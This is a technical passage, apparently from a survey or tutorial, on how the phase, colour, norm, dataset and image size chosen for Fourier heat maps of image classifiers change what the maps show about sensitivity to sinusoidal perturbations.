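Consider a single channel whose weight at some frequency is large enough to give a shift of 4 at the best phase. The actual shift is 4 times the cosine of the distance from that phase:

| Distance from the best phase | Shift | Value of the cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4.00 | 49% |
| 30° | 3.46 | 46% |
| 45° | 2.83 | 40% |
| 60° | 2.00 | 25% |
| 75° | 1.04 | 8% |
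| 90° | 0.00 | 2% |

At 90 degrees, the stripes are a quarter of a cycle away from where the weights would respond to them most strongly. The classifier's positive and negative weights each cover equal amounts of light and dark, so the products cancel. The cell is as blue as it would be if the classifier ignored the frequency. If the weight phases of a linear classifier were spread evenly, one cell out of six in a map made at a single phase would be within 15 degrees of complete cancellation.

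A random sign doesn't help with an ordinary cell, because reversing the sign moves the stripes by half a cycle, and half a cycle from a blind spot is another blind spot. Only a pattern about a quarter of a cycle away reveals the missing sensitivity. The sign matters at the self-mirrored frequencies, because it is the only thing the phase can change there. At zero frequency, for example, a channel-aligned map with a fixed 45-degree phase and no random sign only tests brightening the images, while a random sign also tests darkening them.

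If the phase of a real network's gradient varied evenly from image to image, the cell in the example would come out at about 32% whichever fixed phase the experimenter chose, because each phase would be good for some images and bad for others. Convolution also reduces the dependence on phase. A convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere, so moving the stripes moves its output without changing its strength. For an ordinary cell, this holds exactly if the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges of the image. Padding with zeros, skipping pixels and using final layers with separate weights for each position all make the response depend on phase again.

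Skipping pixels also mixes frequencies. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that when a linear layer moves its filter two pixels at a time, each direction of greatest sensitivity can combine several sinusoids. In an image 32 pixels wide, the frequencies of these sinusoids are 16 steps apart, because sinusoids with that spacing look the same after the layer drops every other pixel. A heat map tests each sinusoid separately, so it can underestimate their combined effect.

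No published experiment appears to compare heat maps of one trained network at different phases. The closest evidence comes from Soklaski and colleagues, who trained a network on images that included sinusoids at phases of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and tested it at 270. At a norm of 2 on CIFAR-10, its error averaged over the cells was 9%, against 46% for standard training. So the robustness carried over to a new phase, though this is a mild test. The new phase is only 30 degrees from one of the old ones, and any sinusoid is a weighted sum of two others of the same frequency at different phases:

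$$\cos(\theta - 270^\circ) = \frac{\cos(\theta-240^\circ) - \cos(\theta-120^\circ)}{\sqrt 3}$$

If a linear classifier became insensitive to the three training phases, it would have to be insensitive to all phases. That isn't guaranteed for a nonlinear network, so the result is somewhat informative.

### Conventions in published maps

*A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) repeats the definition of Yin and colleagues almost word for word, leaving the phase unspecified and giving each channel a random sign. *Neural Image Compression* (2023) applies the map to compression software instead of a classifier. Its cells show the quality of the decompressed image, so warm colours mean better quality, and its formula uses one random sign per image rather than one per channel.

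*Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap* (Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, 2024), which trains networks on images with added sinusoids, describes a different rule for its heat maps. Each channel has its own $r$ and $v$, and $r$ is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

| | Phase | Sign or strength | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Not specified | −1 or 1 | Separate sign in each channel |
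| Soklaski and colleagues | 45° in the definition, three quarters of a cycle for test maps | None, or −1 or 1 | Both channel-aligned and random-sign |
| Tsuzuku and Sato | −45°, from the coefficients $1+i$ and $1-i$ | None | Channel-aligned |
| Vaish and colleagues | Not specified for the maps | Any value from −1 to 1 | Separate strength in each channel |
| *Neural Image Compression* | Not specified | −1 or 1 | One sign per image |

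The 45-degree phase used by Soklaski and colleagues and the −45-degree phase used by Tsuzuku and Sato are exactly a quarter of a cycle apart. At a frequency where a linear classifier has a weight phase of 45 degrees, the first convention gives no shift and the second gives the largest possible one. If the three-quarter-cycle phase is added to the 45 degrees built into rAI-toolbox, the test patterns of Soklaski and colleagues are the same as those of Tsuzuku and Sato, apart from a possible change of sign.

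The choice of cell in each mirrored pair also matters, because a fixed phase puts the stripes at different positions in the two cells. These positions are a quarter of a cycle apart with either convention, so computing both halves of the map tests two phases, one in each half. Tsuzuku and Sato's procedure loops over all frequencies and so tests both phases, though they don't mention this. If mirrored cells differ by more than sampling noise can explain, and the difference isn't an indexing error, then the network is sensitive to phase.

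The random strength that Vaish and colleagues describe has a larger effect than a change of phase usually would. In the linear example with one shared $r$, a nominal shift of 4 produces shifts spread evenly from −4 to 4, and the cell falls from 49% to 25%, the same value that a random sign gives at half the norm. For a nominal shift of 2, the cell falls from 25% to 10%. Their code may draw only −1 or 1, and the description may be loose, so a comparison with their maps should start from the code.

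Their formula for the training sinusoids has a similar trap. It puts $\pi/4$ inside the bracket that the frequency multiplies:

$$R\sin\left(2\pi f\,(u\cos\omega + v\sin\omega - \pi/4)\right)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are pixel positions, $\omega$ is the direction and $R$ is the amplitude. As written, the $\pi/4$ is a distance rather than an angle, so the phase shifts by about 283 degrees each time $f$ rises by one. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a cosine with no phase. These details matter little for training, where variety is welcome, but anyone who uses the formula to make a heat map will get a different phase at each frequency.

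### Averaging over phase or taking the worst case

Averaging the error over all phases gives 32% in the example with a peak shift of 4. This average depends on the size of the weight but not on its phase, so it measures what most readers want to know from a heat map, which is how much stripes of a given width and direction raise the error, wherever they fall. Two phases a quarter of a cycle apart, each with a random sign, are not quite enough to estimate it, because their average ranges from 26% to 40% depending on how they line up with the weights. Four phases at steps of 45 degrees give 32% or 33% in every case.

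Testing four phases also quadruples the computing time if each one uses the full test set. Drawing a random phase between 0 and 360 degrees for each image, instead of a random sign, keeps the number of classifications the same and makes the cell's value an estimate of the average over phases. The self-mirrored cells still need their special normalisation.

Vision scientists handle phase by measuring the response at many phases and summarising the results. *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024) shows its model of early vision 12 gratings at each frequency, spaced 30 degrees apart in phase. For units modelled on complex cells, neurons whose response hardly depends on phase, it uses the mean response. For all other units, it uses the amplitude of the response's rise and fall over one cycle. A linear classifier's score belongs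 in the second group because its mean shift over all phases is zero. For one channel, the amplitude of the shift is $\sqrt2\,v\,|\hat W|$, so someone with access to the scores can recover the weight magnitude exactly, while error rates only give it indirectly.

The worst-case phase can be chosen in two ways. Choosing the single phase that causes the most errors across the whole test set measures the risk from one fixed pattern, and gives 49% in the example. Choosing the worst phase separately for each image moves every image towards the wrong class, and the cell rises to 97.7%. This second method is an adversarial attack restricted to one frequency. Its error rate can exceed 50% even for a linear classifier with two classes, so it isn't comparable with an ordinary heat map.

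Taking the highest error across phases also biases the result upward, because each estimate is noisy. If eight phases all have a true error of 50% and each is estimated from its own sample of 1,000 images, the highest estimate will average about 52%. Using the same images for all phases reduces this bias. Choosing the phase on one set of images and measuring its error on another removes it.

### Grey stripes and coloured stripes

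Each term in $\Delta$'s sum over channels has a sign, so the contributions of red, green and blue can cancel. For example, a classifier whose weights at one frequency are in the proportion $(1, -1, 0)$ responds to red minus green and ignores blue. We can choose $v$ and the phase so that a weight of 1 in one channel gives a shift of 2.

Channel-aligned stripes are grey. Red contributes $+2$ and green contributes $-2$, which cancel, so the cell stays at 2.3% however large $v$ is. With random signs, red and green have opposite signs half of the time, and the shift is then 4 in one direction or the other. Otherwise the shift is zero, so the cell is the average of 48.9% and 2.3%, or about 26%.

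| Weights for red, green and blue | Channel-aligned map | Random-sign map |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0, 0)$ | 25% | 25% |
| $(1, 1, 0)$ | 49% | 26% |
| $(1, -1, 0)$ | 2% | 26% |
| $(1, 1, 1)$ | 50% | 31% |

(The channel-aligned values assume one random sign shared by the three channels.)

The second and third rows have the same value in the last column. A random-sign map is the same for a classifier that adds red and green as for one that subtracts them, because the random signs erase the signs of the weights. A channel-aligned map separates the two, but it gives the subtracting classifier a blue cell, which a reader could mistake for robustness at this frequency. Reading both maps together shows which kind of classifier it is.

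If each colour channel gets a random sign, all three signs agree a quarter of the time, and the stripes are grey. Otherwise one channel opposes the other two, and the stripes are yellow and blue, red and cyan, or green and magenta. A perturbation's energy can be split into a grey part, which is equal in all channels, and a colour part, which is the remainder. The energy is all grey when the channels share the same sign, but on average one third grey and two thirds colour for a random-sign perturbation of the same norm.

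Trained networks do learn opposite weights for different colours. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (Harris, Mihai and Hare, 2019) reports opponent cells, which one colour excites and another inhibits, in the early layers of convolutional networks. Some are double-opponent cells, which compare colours and positions at the same time. A related study, *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020), tests for spatial opponency with grey gratings at many rotations, frequencies and phases. A unit with weights of exactly $(1,-1,0)$ would not react to any of these gratings.

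Soklaski and colleagues seem to have made the only direct comparison of the two kinds of map. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, channel-aligned stripes tended to cause more errors at high frequencies, and random-sign stripes at middle and low ones. A network trained with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each image, looked fairly robust compared with standard training when they used random signs, but its error on CIFAR-10 reached 80% at high frequencies when they used channel-aligned stripes of norm 2.

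This is partly because grey stripes make up only a quarter of the random-sign draws, so an 80% error rate on them adds 20 percentage points to the cell's error rate. If the network makes few errors on the coloured stripes, the cell can stay below 30%.

The frequency pattern plausibly arises because fine detail in photographs is mostly variation in brightness, so networks learn to use fine detail in brightness rather than colour. *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders* (2021) found a similar pattern in networks trained to reconstruct images. They were most sensitive to grey gratings at intermediate frequencies and to coloured gratings at low frequencies, and their sensitivity to colour covered a much narrower range. These networks don't classify images, so the match is suggestive at best.

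Even the two maps together don't cover all colour patterns. Tsuzuku and Sato proved that, for a stack of linear convolutional layers whose filters move one pixel at a time, the most sensitive direction is one Fourier function multiplied by a complex number for each input channel. The size of each number sets the strength of the stripes in that channel, and its angle sets their phase. Their attack uses only one of the many possible combinations, the same pattern in every channel. Random signs add only phase differences of half a cycle between channels.

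Suppose a classifier has equal weights for red and green, but with phases a quarter of a cycle apart. If the largest shift from either channel alone is 2, then stripes with the same phase in both channels produce a shift of at most 2.8, with or without random signs, and an error of 40%. Moving the green stripes a quarter of a cycle relative to the red ones produces the maximum shift of 4 and an error of 49%. Drawing an independent random phase for each channel includes such patterns without extra computation, but, like random signs, it hides whether the classifier responds to brightness or to colour.

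## Choosing the size of the perturbation

The same network can have a mostly blue heat map or a mostly red one, depending on the perturbation norm $v$. For a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, Soklaski and colleagues report an average error across the map of 24% at norm 1 and 68% at norm 4. No single value is correct, but a poor choice can hide the differences between cells or networks that the map is meant to show.

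### What a fixed norm holds equal

A fixed $\ell_2$ norm $v$ gives the perturbation the same energy in every cell, and so the same root-mean-square (RMS) pixel change, which is $v/\sqrt{N}$ for an image with $N$ pixels. For a 32 by 32 image and $v = 4$, the RMS change is 0.125, or about 32 on a 0 to 255 pixel scale. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.125 has about the same energy, spread over all frequencies.

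The largest change to a single pixel differs a little between cells, from 32 to 45 steps at norm 4.

Visibility to people varies more and depends on the viewing distance. Human sensitivity peaks at 2 to 4 cycles per degree of the visual field, according to *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025). On a typical monitor with 60 pixels per degree, the finest stripes in a CIFAR-10 image have 30 cycles per degree, far above this peak. If the viewer enlarges the image tenfold, the same stripes have 3 cycles per degree, which is at the peak.

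Cai and colleagues describe contrast constancy, a 1975 finding by Georgeson and Sullivan that a pattern's apparent contrast hardly depends on its frequency once the pattern is well above the limit of visibility. Stripes of norm 4 on a mid-grey CIFAR-10 image have a contrast of about 0.66 on a standard screen (the difference between the lightest and darkest luminance, divided by their sum), so they should look about equally strong at every frequency that the eye can resolve. Much weaker stripes could be obvious at one frequency and invisible at another. A photograph also hides stripes that resemble its own content in frequency and orientation, an effect called contrast masking.

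The largest differences are in the size of the stripes relative to the image's own energy. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) measures an image's energy at radial frequency $r$ by averaging over the circle $L_r$ of frequencies at that distance from zero:

$$\mathrm{ESD}_r(X) = \frac{1}{|L_r|}\sum_{(k,l)\in L_r} |F[k,l]|^2$$

In photographs, the amplitude falls roughly as $1/r$, so relative to the image's own content, stripes of a fixed norm are about 16 times as large at 16 cycles per image as at one cycle. If a network failed whenever the added stripes reached a certain fraction of the image's own amplitude at that frequency, its fixed-norm map would have a blue centre and red edges, even though the network would be equally sensitive to every frequency relative to the image's content.

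### Alternatives to a fixed $\ell_2$ norm

Within one map of sinusoids, fixing the $\ell_\infty$ norm instead of the $\ell_2$ norm makes little difference, because the ratio between the peak and the RMS change varies by a factor of at most $\sqrt 2$. If Tsuzuku and Sato's formula uses one $\epsilon$ for all cells, every pattern in their map has an $\ell_2$ norm of $2\epsilon$, including the self-mirrored ones. Their $\ell_\infty$ value is then the peak of an ordinary wave.

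The choice of norm matters when the patterns have different shapes. Tsuzuku and Sato also replaced each sinusoid with its sign, which gives stripes with hard edges. At the same peak, these square waves have twice the energy of the sinusoids. At 10/255 on ImageNet, the square waves raised the flip rate from 34.6% to 44.1% for GoogLeNet, but only from 38.7% to 40.1% for ResNet-50. At 20/255, their flip rates were slightly lower than those of the sinusoids on ResNet-50 and DenseNet. At equal $\ell_2$ norm, the square waves would have been weaker and would probably have compared less favourably.

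The third option is to scale the stripes by the natural image spectrum. For an ordinary cell, the norm would be

$$v_{k,l} = \rho\sqrt{2}\;\mathbb{E}\,|F[k,l]|$$

where the average runs over a set of photographs and $\rho$ is the chosen fraction of their typical content. The factor $\sqrt 2$ is there because the image's own stripes have two mirrored weights, and it disappears at the self-mirrored frequencies. With amplitudes that fall as $1/r$, a norm of 1 at four cycles per image becomes 4 at one cycle and 0.5 at eight. Large values of $\rho$ quickly cause clipping near the centre of the map, and small ones produce changes near the edge that disappear if the script rounds pixels to whole steps out of 255.

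Yin and colleagues used the same idea with a different spectrum to make "fog noise", random noise whose strength at each frequency matches the typical effect of the fog corruption.

These scalings suit different questions:

- A fixed $\ell_2$ norm shows which frequencies cause the most errors for a given amount of energy. It is the natural choice for comparisons with random noise.
- A fixed $\ell_\infty$ norm shows how much damage is possible if no pixel may change by more than a set amount. This is a security question, and many adversarial attacks use the same limit.
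- Scaling by the image spectrum shows which frequencies are fragile relative to how much content photographs normally have there.

### Published settings on one scale

The amplitude formula converts between norms and peaks. The last column below gives the norm that produces the same amplitude on a 32 by 32 image. This is the original norm multiplied by 32 and divided by the image width.

| Setting | Norm per channel | Peak change, out of 255 | RMS change, out of 255 | Equivalent norm at 32 by 32 |
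|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuzuku and Sato, CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.9 |
| Tsuzuku and Sato, ImageNet | 12.4 | 20 | 14 | 1.8 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet, main map | 15.7 | 25 | 18 | 2.2 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet, example images | 24 | 39 | 27 | 3.4 |
| Yin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 4 | 45 | 32 | 4.0 |
| Yin and colleagues, ImageNet, appendix | 40 | 64 | 46 | 5.7 |

The perturbations in the two original CIFAR-10 maps differ by a factor of 4.5 in amplitude, or about 20 in energy. A smaller change, from norm 1 to norm 4, raised the average error of one network from 24% to 68%. A reader comparing the two maps could easily mistake the effect of the different norms for a difference between networks.

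Studies that use perturbations of similar size can get similar results. Tsuzuku and Sato tested a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, and their most damaging sinusoid changed 82.3% of predictions at a norm of about 0.9. Soklaski and colleagues used the same family of networks and report an error of 83% in the worst cell at norm 1.

The ImageNet results show the same dependence on size. When Tsuzuku and Sato doubled the peak from 10/255 to 20/255, using one frequency for all networks, the flip rate for ResNet-50 rose from 38.7% to 68.5%. Yin and colleagues found that sinusoids could push accuracy below 30% at norm 15.7 and below 10% at norm 24. At norm 40, accuracy was at most 5% over a large area around the centre of the map.

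A CIFAR-10 map and an ImageNet map aren't comparable even at equal amplitude. In the linear classifier of the previous section, the score shifts in proportion to $v$, and at equal amplitude $v$ is seven times as large on a $224 \times 224$ image as on a $32 \times 32$ one. The two networks also have different weights, so using equal $v$ instead wouldn't make the maps comparable either.

The notation can also mislead. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tests vision-language models, which answer questions about images, with low-frequency, high-frequency and unfiltered Gaussian noise. Its formula multiplies the noise by $\epsilon$, which ranges from 1/255 to 16/255, so some pixels can change by several times $\epsilon$, even though these values look like $\ell_\infty$ limits. As written, the formula also doesn't restore the energy that filtering removes, so the reported flip rates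 of about 50% for all three types of noise may not correspond to equal amounts of noise.

### Floor and ceiling effects

Soklaski and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks at four perturbation norms. One network had standard training, one used AugMix, and one used AugMix with sinusoids among its image alterations. In each table entry below, the first number is the average error over the heat map, and the number in brackets is the error in the map's worst cell.

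| Norm | Peak change, out of 255 | Standard training | AugMix | AugMix with sinusoids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 24% (83%) | 12% (38%) | 6% (8%) |
| 2 | 23 | 46% (88%) | 28% (83%) | 9% (15%) |
| 3 | 34 | 60% (90%) | 42% (89%) | 13% (27%) |
| 4 | 45 | 68% (90%) | 53% (90%) | 19% (44%) |

The errors on unaltered images were 5.7%, 5.1% and 5.2%, which are the lower limits of the three maps. The upper limit is about 90%, the error of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

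A large perturbation can hide differences between networks because their worst-cell errors reach a ceiling. At norm 1, AugMix reduces the worst-cell error from 83% to 38%, which looks like a large gain in robustness. At norm 4, the error is 90% for both networks. Someone who reported only the worst cell at norm 4 would conclude that AugMix does nothing against the most damaging sinusoid.

At the other end, the network trained with sinusoids has an error at norm 1 that is less than 3 percentage points above its clean error even in the worst cell, so its map would be almost uniformly blue. At norm 4, the error in its worst cell reaches 44%, against an average of 19%, and weak spots become visible. Soklaski and colleagues didn't train this network on norms above 2, so the last two rows also test whether its robustness extends to stripes stronger than those it was trained on.

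When the error rate is near its floor, the margin is more informative. *Same Answer, Different Representations* found that stronger noise steadily reduced the models' margins even on images where the answer stayed the same.

The three networks rank the same at every norm in this table, but in general the ranking can change with the norm. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the adversarially trained network of Yin and colleagues has an error of 12.75%, compared with 3.74% for their network with standard training. With high-frequency sinusoids of norm 4, the adversarially trained network makes far fewer errors than the other, so the ranking at those frequencies must reverse somewhere between norm 0 and norm 4. Anyone claiming that one network is more robust at a frequency should therefore specify the norm or range of norms.

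Relative measures don't solve this problem. In the table, standard training has 100% more errors than AugMix at norm 1, but only 28% more at norm 4. Ueno and colleagues rank pruned networks by such a percentage but don't state the norm. Two of the older pruning methods score 5.02% and 5.01%, and their own method scores 0.52%. Their method differs from the older two by a large gap, but the size of that gap would probably change with the norm, and the order of the two older methods could easily reverse.

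### Finding a threshold for each frequency

Instead of fixing the norm and measuring the error, we can fix an error rate $E^*$ and find the smallest norm that reaches it:

$$v^*_{k,l} = \min\{v : E_{k,l}(v) \ge E^*\}, \qquad S_{k,l} = \frac{1}{v^*_{k,l}}$$

A map of $v^*$ is a threshold map, and $S$ is the sensitivity. The advantage of a threshold map is clearest for a linear classifier with one colour channel. Suppose that stripes of the same norm shift the classifier's score by 4 at one frequency and by 8 at another. In the worked example of the previous section, these shifts would give errors of 49% and 50%, so the two cells would look identical. But an error of 25% requires a shift of only 2, which takes half the original norm at the first frequency and a quarter at the second. The threshold map shows this twofold difference, and any other reachable target error would give the same ratio.

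Thresholds also show how much stronger a perturbation one network can withstand than another. In the table above, the network with standard training reaches an average error of 46% at norm 2. The AugMix network would reach the same error at about norm 3.4, by linear interpolation between norms 3 and 4. Averaged over the map, it therefore withstands stripes about 1.7 times as strong.

The target error must be above the clean error of every network and below the ceiling. A target of 50% works for ten classes, but with two classes and random signs the ceiling is also about 50%, so 25% is safer. To find the threshold, an experimenter can start with a range of norms, such as 0.25 to 8 for a 32-pixel image, and repeatedly halve it on a logarithmic scale. Six halvings locate the threshold to within about 6%. Including the tests at the two ends of the range, a threshold map takes about eight times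 as much computation as an ordinary one.

This search assumes that the error keeps rising with the norm. Clipping and nonlinear responses can break that assumption, so a few cells are worth checking at evenly spaced norms. If a cell doesn't reach the target within the range, the map should show its threshold as "above 8", not 8.

### Contrast sensitivity in people and networks

Vision scientists have used thresholds of this kind since the 1960s. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network and beyond* describes the usual procedure. An observer looks at sinusoidal stripes on a grey background and reports whether they are visible. The threshold is the contrast at which the observer detects them half the time, and the sensitivity is its reciprocal. Plotting sensitivity against frequency gives the contrast sensitivity function. *Edges and gradients in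 lightness illusions* reports that this function peaks at 3 cycles per degree in the classic measurements by Campbell and Robson.

Contrast sensitivity has to be measured from actual responses. Textbooks often illustrate the contrast sensitivity function with a chart of stripes that become finer in one direction and fainter in the other. The edge of the visible stripes seems to trace the viewer's own sensitivity curve. Tardif, Watson and colleagues (2021) tested this with 170 people in *The Curve Visible on the Campbell-Robson Chart Is Not the Contrast Sensitivity Function* and found that the two curves are not the same.

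High sensitivity is a strength in a contrast sensitivity function, where the observer's task is to detect the stripes, but a weakness in a threshold map, where the stripes interfere with recognising something else. For example, *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) trained an 18-layer network to detect sinusoids in noise, and the network's sensitivity was on average only 2.9% below the theoretical optimum. This result does not show how well such a network would ignore stripes on a photograph of a dog.

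Critical band masking is closer to a threshold map, because it measures how much noise in each frequency band prevents recognition. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) applied it to 14 people and 76 networks. They added noise to greyscale ImageNet photographs in seven bands, each one octave (a doubling of frequency) wide, and estimated the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50% on 16 categories. They first reduced the images to 20% of their original contrast so that they could add strong noise without clipping. People were sensitive to a range of frequencies about one octave wide, while the networks' ranges were 2.3 to 6.0 octaves wide. The estimates are coarse, because the study used only four nonzero noise levels, each double the last, and about 30 images for each combination of level and band.

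In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) instead looked for the smallest $\ell_2$ change that flips each image's prediction, using only patterns from one frequency band at a time. On ImageNet, networks with standard training needed much larger changes at high frequencies than at low ones. On CIFAR-10, the sizes varied less across frequencies. These are worst-case thresholds, because the search can combine several patterns and choose their signs for each image. A threshold map uses one fixed pattern, so its thresholds will usually be higher.

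Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) measured contrast sensitivity in chat models that accept images, in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They showed each model noise filtered to a narrow band of frequencies, at 160 contrasts from 0 to 0.8, and asked whether the image contained a pattern. To the share of "yes" answers at contrast $c$, they fitted the curve

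$$P(c) = 1 - e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the position of the curve and $\beta$ its steepness. The 50% threshold is then $\alpha(\ln 2)^{1/\beta}$. Across eight open models, the correlation with the human sensitivity curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched both its shape and its height.

The wording of the question also affected the results. This is a serious problem for the method, because a model that tends to answer "yes" will appear more sensitive. In the fitted curve, $P(0)$ is always zero, so the curve cannot account for "yes" answers to blank images.

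They then added noise to photographs in different frequency bands, with the same RMS size in each band, and measured classification accuracy. This is a fixed-$\ell_2$ test with bands instead of single frequencies. For the two models they show, both from the InternVL3 family, accuracy fell most at the frequencies where the models were best at detecting patterns. Detection thresholds may therefore predict which stripes disrupt classification, but two related models are weak evidence for this.

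Thresholds can't replace maps at larger norms either. Human sensitivity varies strongly with frequency near the threshold but hardly at all for high-contrast patterns. Cai and colleagues tested 45 vision models and found that only some, such as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, responded roughly equally to high-contrast patterns of different frequencies. In the others, the response varied irregularly with frequency.

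### A rule for picking and reporting norms

A good first step is a quick sweep over several perturbation norms, using a few hundred images and a few dozen frequencies spread over the map. For 32-pixel images, norms of 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and 8 cover the useful range for most networks. For other sizes, the corresponding norms are these values multiplied by the image width divided by 32, which gives 3.5 to 56 for 224-pixel images.

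The next step is to choose the norm at which the baseline network's average error is about halfway between its clean error and the ceiling. For the standard network of Soklaski and colleagues, halfway is 48%, so norm 2 is a good choice. It also helps to choose a second norm in the same way for the most robust network in the comparison, and to show every network at both norms with the same colour scale. If many cells are still within a few percentage points of the floor or ceiling, a third norm or a threshold map is useful. If the networks rank differently at different norms, it is better to report that than an overall ranking.

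The caption should give everything a reader needs to convert the norm, for example, "$\ell_2$ norm 2 per channel, 32 by 32 images, pixel values from 0 to 1, wave amplitude 23/255, clipped after perturbation, clean error 5.7%."

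## Choosing the dataset, the image size and the error measure

A ResNet-50 (a 50-layer convolutional network) with standard training has an average error of 69% across its heat map for CIFAR-10, but 23% across its map for SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, computed both maps at norm 4 on 32 by 32 images. The CIFAR-10 network makes most errors at medium to high frequencies, and the SVHN network at low to medium ones.

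| Training and test images | Clean error | Average error at norm 3 | Average error at norm 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 3.6% | 18.1% | 22.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 59.2% | 68.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 23.8% | 77.7% | 85.1% |

The CIFAR-10 averages are within a percentage point of the 60% and 68% that Soklaski and colleagues found with a different network, so the gap between datasets is unlikely to be caused by one laboratory's code.

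The difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 isn't due to the images alone, though. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained for 40 epochs on SVHN and 150 on CIFAR-10, with different learning rates, and telling digits apart is an easier task. In a cleaner test, they kept the CIFAR-10 classes and changed only the images. Training on images with severe noise, blur, JPEG compression or pixelation moved the input-gradient spectrum towards lower frequencies.

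Tsuzuku and Sato drew maps for six datasets in 2018. Most of their convolutional networks had clear sensitive areas on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes), SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On MNIST, they usually didn't. On ImageNet, the networks were most sensitive at middle frequencies and fairly robust at high ones. The brightness of these maps isn't comparable across datasets, because the peak change to a pixel was 10/255 for CIFAR, 20/255 for ImageNet and 30/255 for the other three. The worst sinusoid changed 90.8% of a Wide ResNet's predictions on SVHN and 82.3% on CIFAR-10, but the sinusoid on SVHN was three times as strong.

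Later work also finds a difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the spectra of adversarial perturbations and finds that those for a standard ImageNet network have less energy at high frequencies than those for its CIFAR-10 counterpart.

Heat maps of classifiers for other kinds of image seem to be rare. Ueno and colleagues trained networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet as well as on CIFAR, but drew heat maps only for CIFAR-10. For medical images, the best evidence comes from input gradients. *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* (Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2024) compares a ResNet-50 pre-trained on ImageNet with one pre-trained on RadImageNet, a collection of about a million radiological images. The ImageNet network had its strongest gradients at middle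 to high frequencies, and the RadImageNet network at low ones. Much of this difference remained after fine-tuning on CT or knee MRI scans.

They also changed the pre-training images. Giving every frequency in the RadImageNet images equal amplitude made the network more sensitive to high frequencies. Removing high frequencies from the ImageNet images made the network pre-trained on them resemble the original RadImageNet network, although they also had to merge the 1,000 classes into three, which may have contributed. Anyone who publishes a map of a fine-tuned network should therefore name both the pre-training and the fine-tuning data.

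In the linear classifier discussed earlier, the training images determine the weights, and so the shift that each sinusoid causes. The test images affect only the margins, so changing them would make the whole map redder or bluer but wouldn't change which frequencies cause the largest shifts. A deep network has different gradients at different images, so changing the test images can also change the map's pattern. A map for judging a network that will classify satellite images, for example, should use satellite images as the test set.

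### Image size and the meaning of "high frequency"

On a CIFAR-10 map, 16 cycles per image and half a cycle per pixel are the same place, the edge. On an ImageNet map they are far apart:

| Frequency along one axis | Cycles per image | Cycles per pixel | Pixels per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a CIFAR-10 map | 16 | 0.5 | 2 |
| The same number of cycles on a 224-pixel image | 16 | 0.071 | 14 |
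| Edge of the main ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues | 31 | 0.138 | 7.2 |
| Edge of a full 224 by 224 map | 112 | 0.5 | 2 |

The main ImageNet map of Yin and colleagues shows the central 63 by 63 frequencies, or 8% of the full spectrum. In cycles per pixel, it covers the same range as the central 9 by 9 cells of a CIFAR-10 map. Their claim that a standard ImageNet network is highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies therefore applies only to patterns with up to 31 cycles along each axis. The map leaves out horizontal and vertical stripes that repeat every 2 to 7 pixels.

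Their full-spectrum map at norm 40 covers these finer stripes. Its area of near-total failure lies around the centre, which implies that the error is lower somewhere further out. This fits Tsuzuku and Sato's finding that ImageNet networks tolerate high frequencies fairly well. The red edge of the 63 by 63 map is therefore probably part of a ring of sensitive middle frequencies rather than the start of a red region that extends to the corners. Comparing the two maps isn't enough to confirm this, because the perturbation in the full map is 2.5 times as strong and the error across most of its centre is close to the maximum.

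Authors also define low and high frequencies differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues call a frequency low if its distance from the centre is less than a sixth of the image width, and high if it is more than a third. On a 224-pixel image, low then means up to 37 cycles, which includes nearly all of the 63 by 63 map. In one measurement on CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues count a frequency as high if it has at least 3 cycles in both directions, which includes 71% of all cells.

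Ueno and colleagues call a CIFAR-10 cell low-frequency if the absolute values of its horizontal and vertical frequencies add up to 8 or less. This covers 145 of the 1,024 cells, or 14%. But their averages for low frequencies, high frequencies and the whole map are consistent only if about 22% of the cells are low-frequency, so their code may use a different boundary. A paper that reports an average over "high frequencies" should give both the image width and the boundary in cycles per image.

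Cycles per image is the better unit for relating stripes to objects, as long as the objects fill about the same share of the picture. The network's filters have a fixed width in pixels, so cycles per pixel is better for relating stripes to them. A map can show both units, one on its lower axis and the other on its upper axis.

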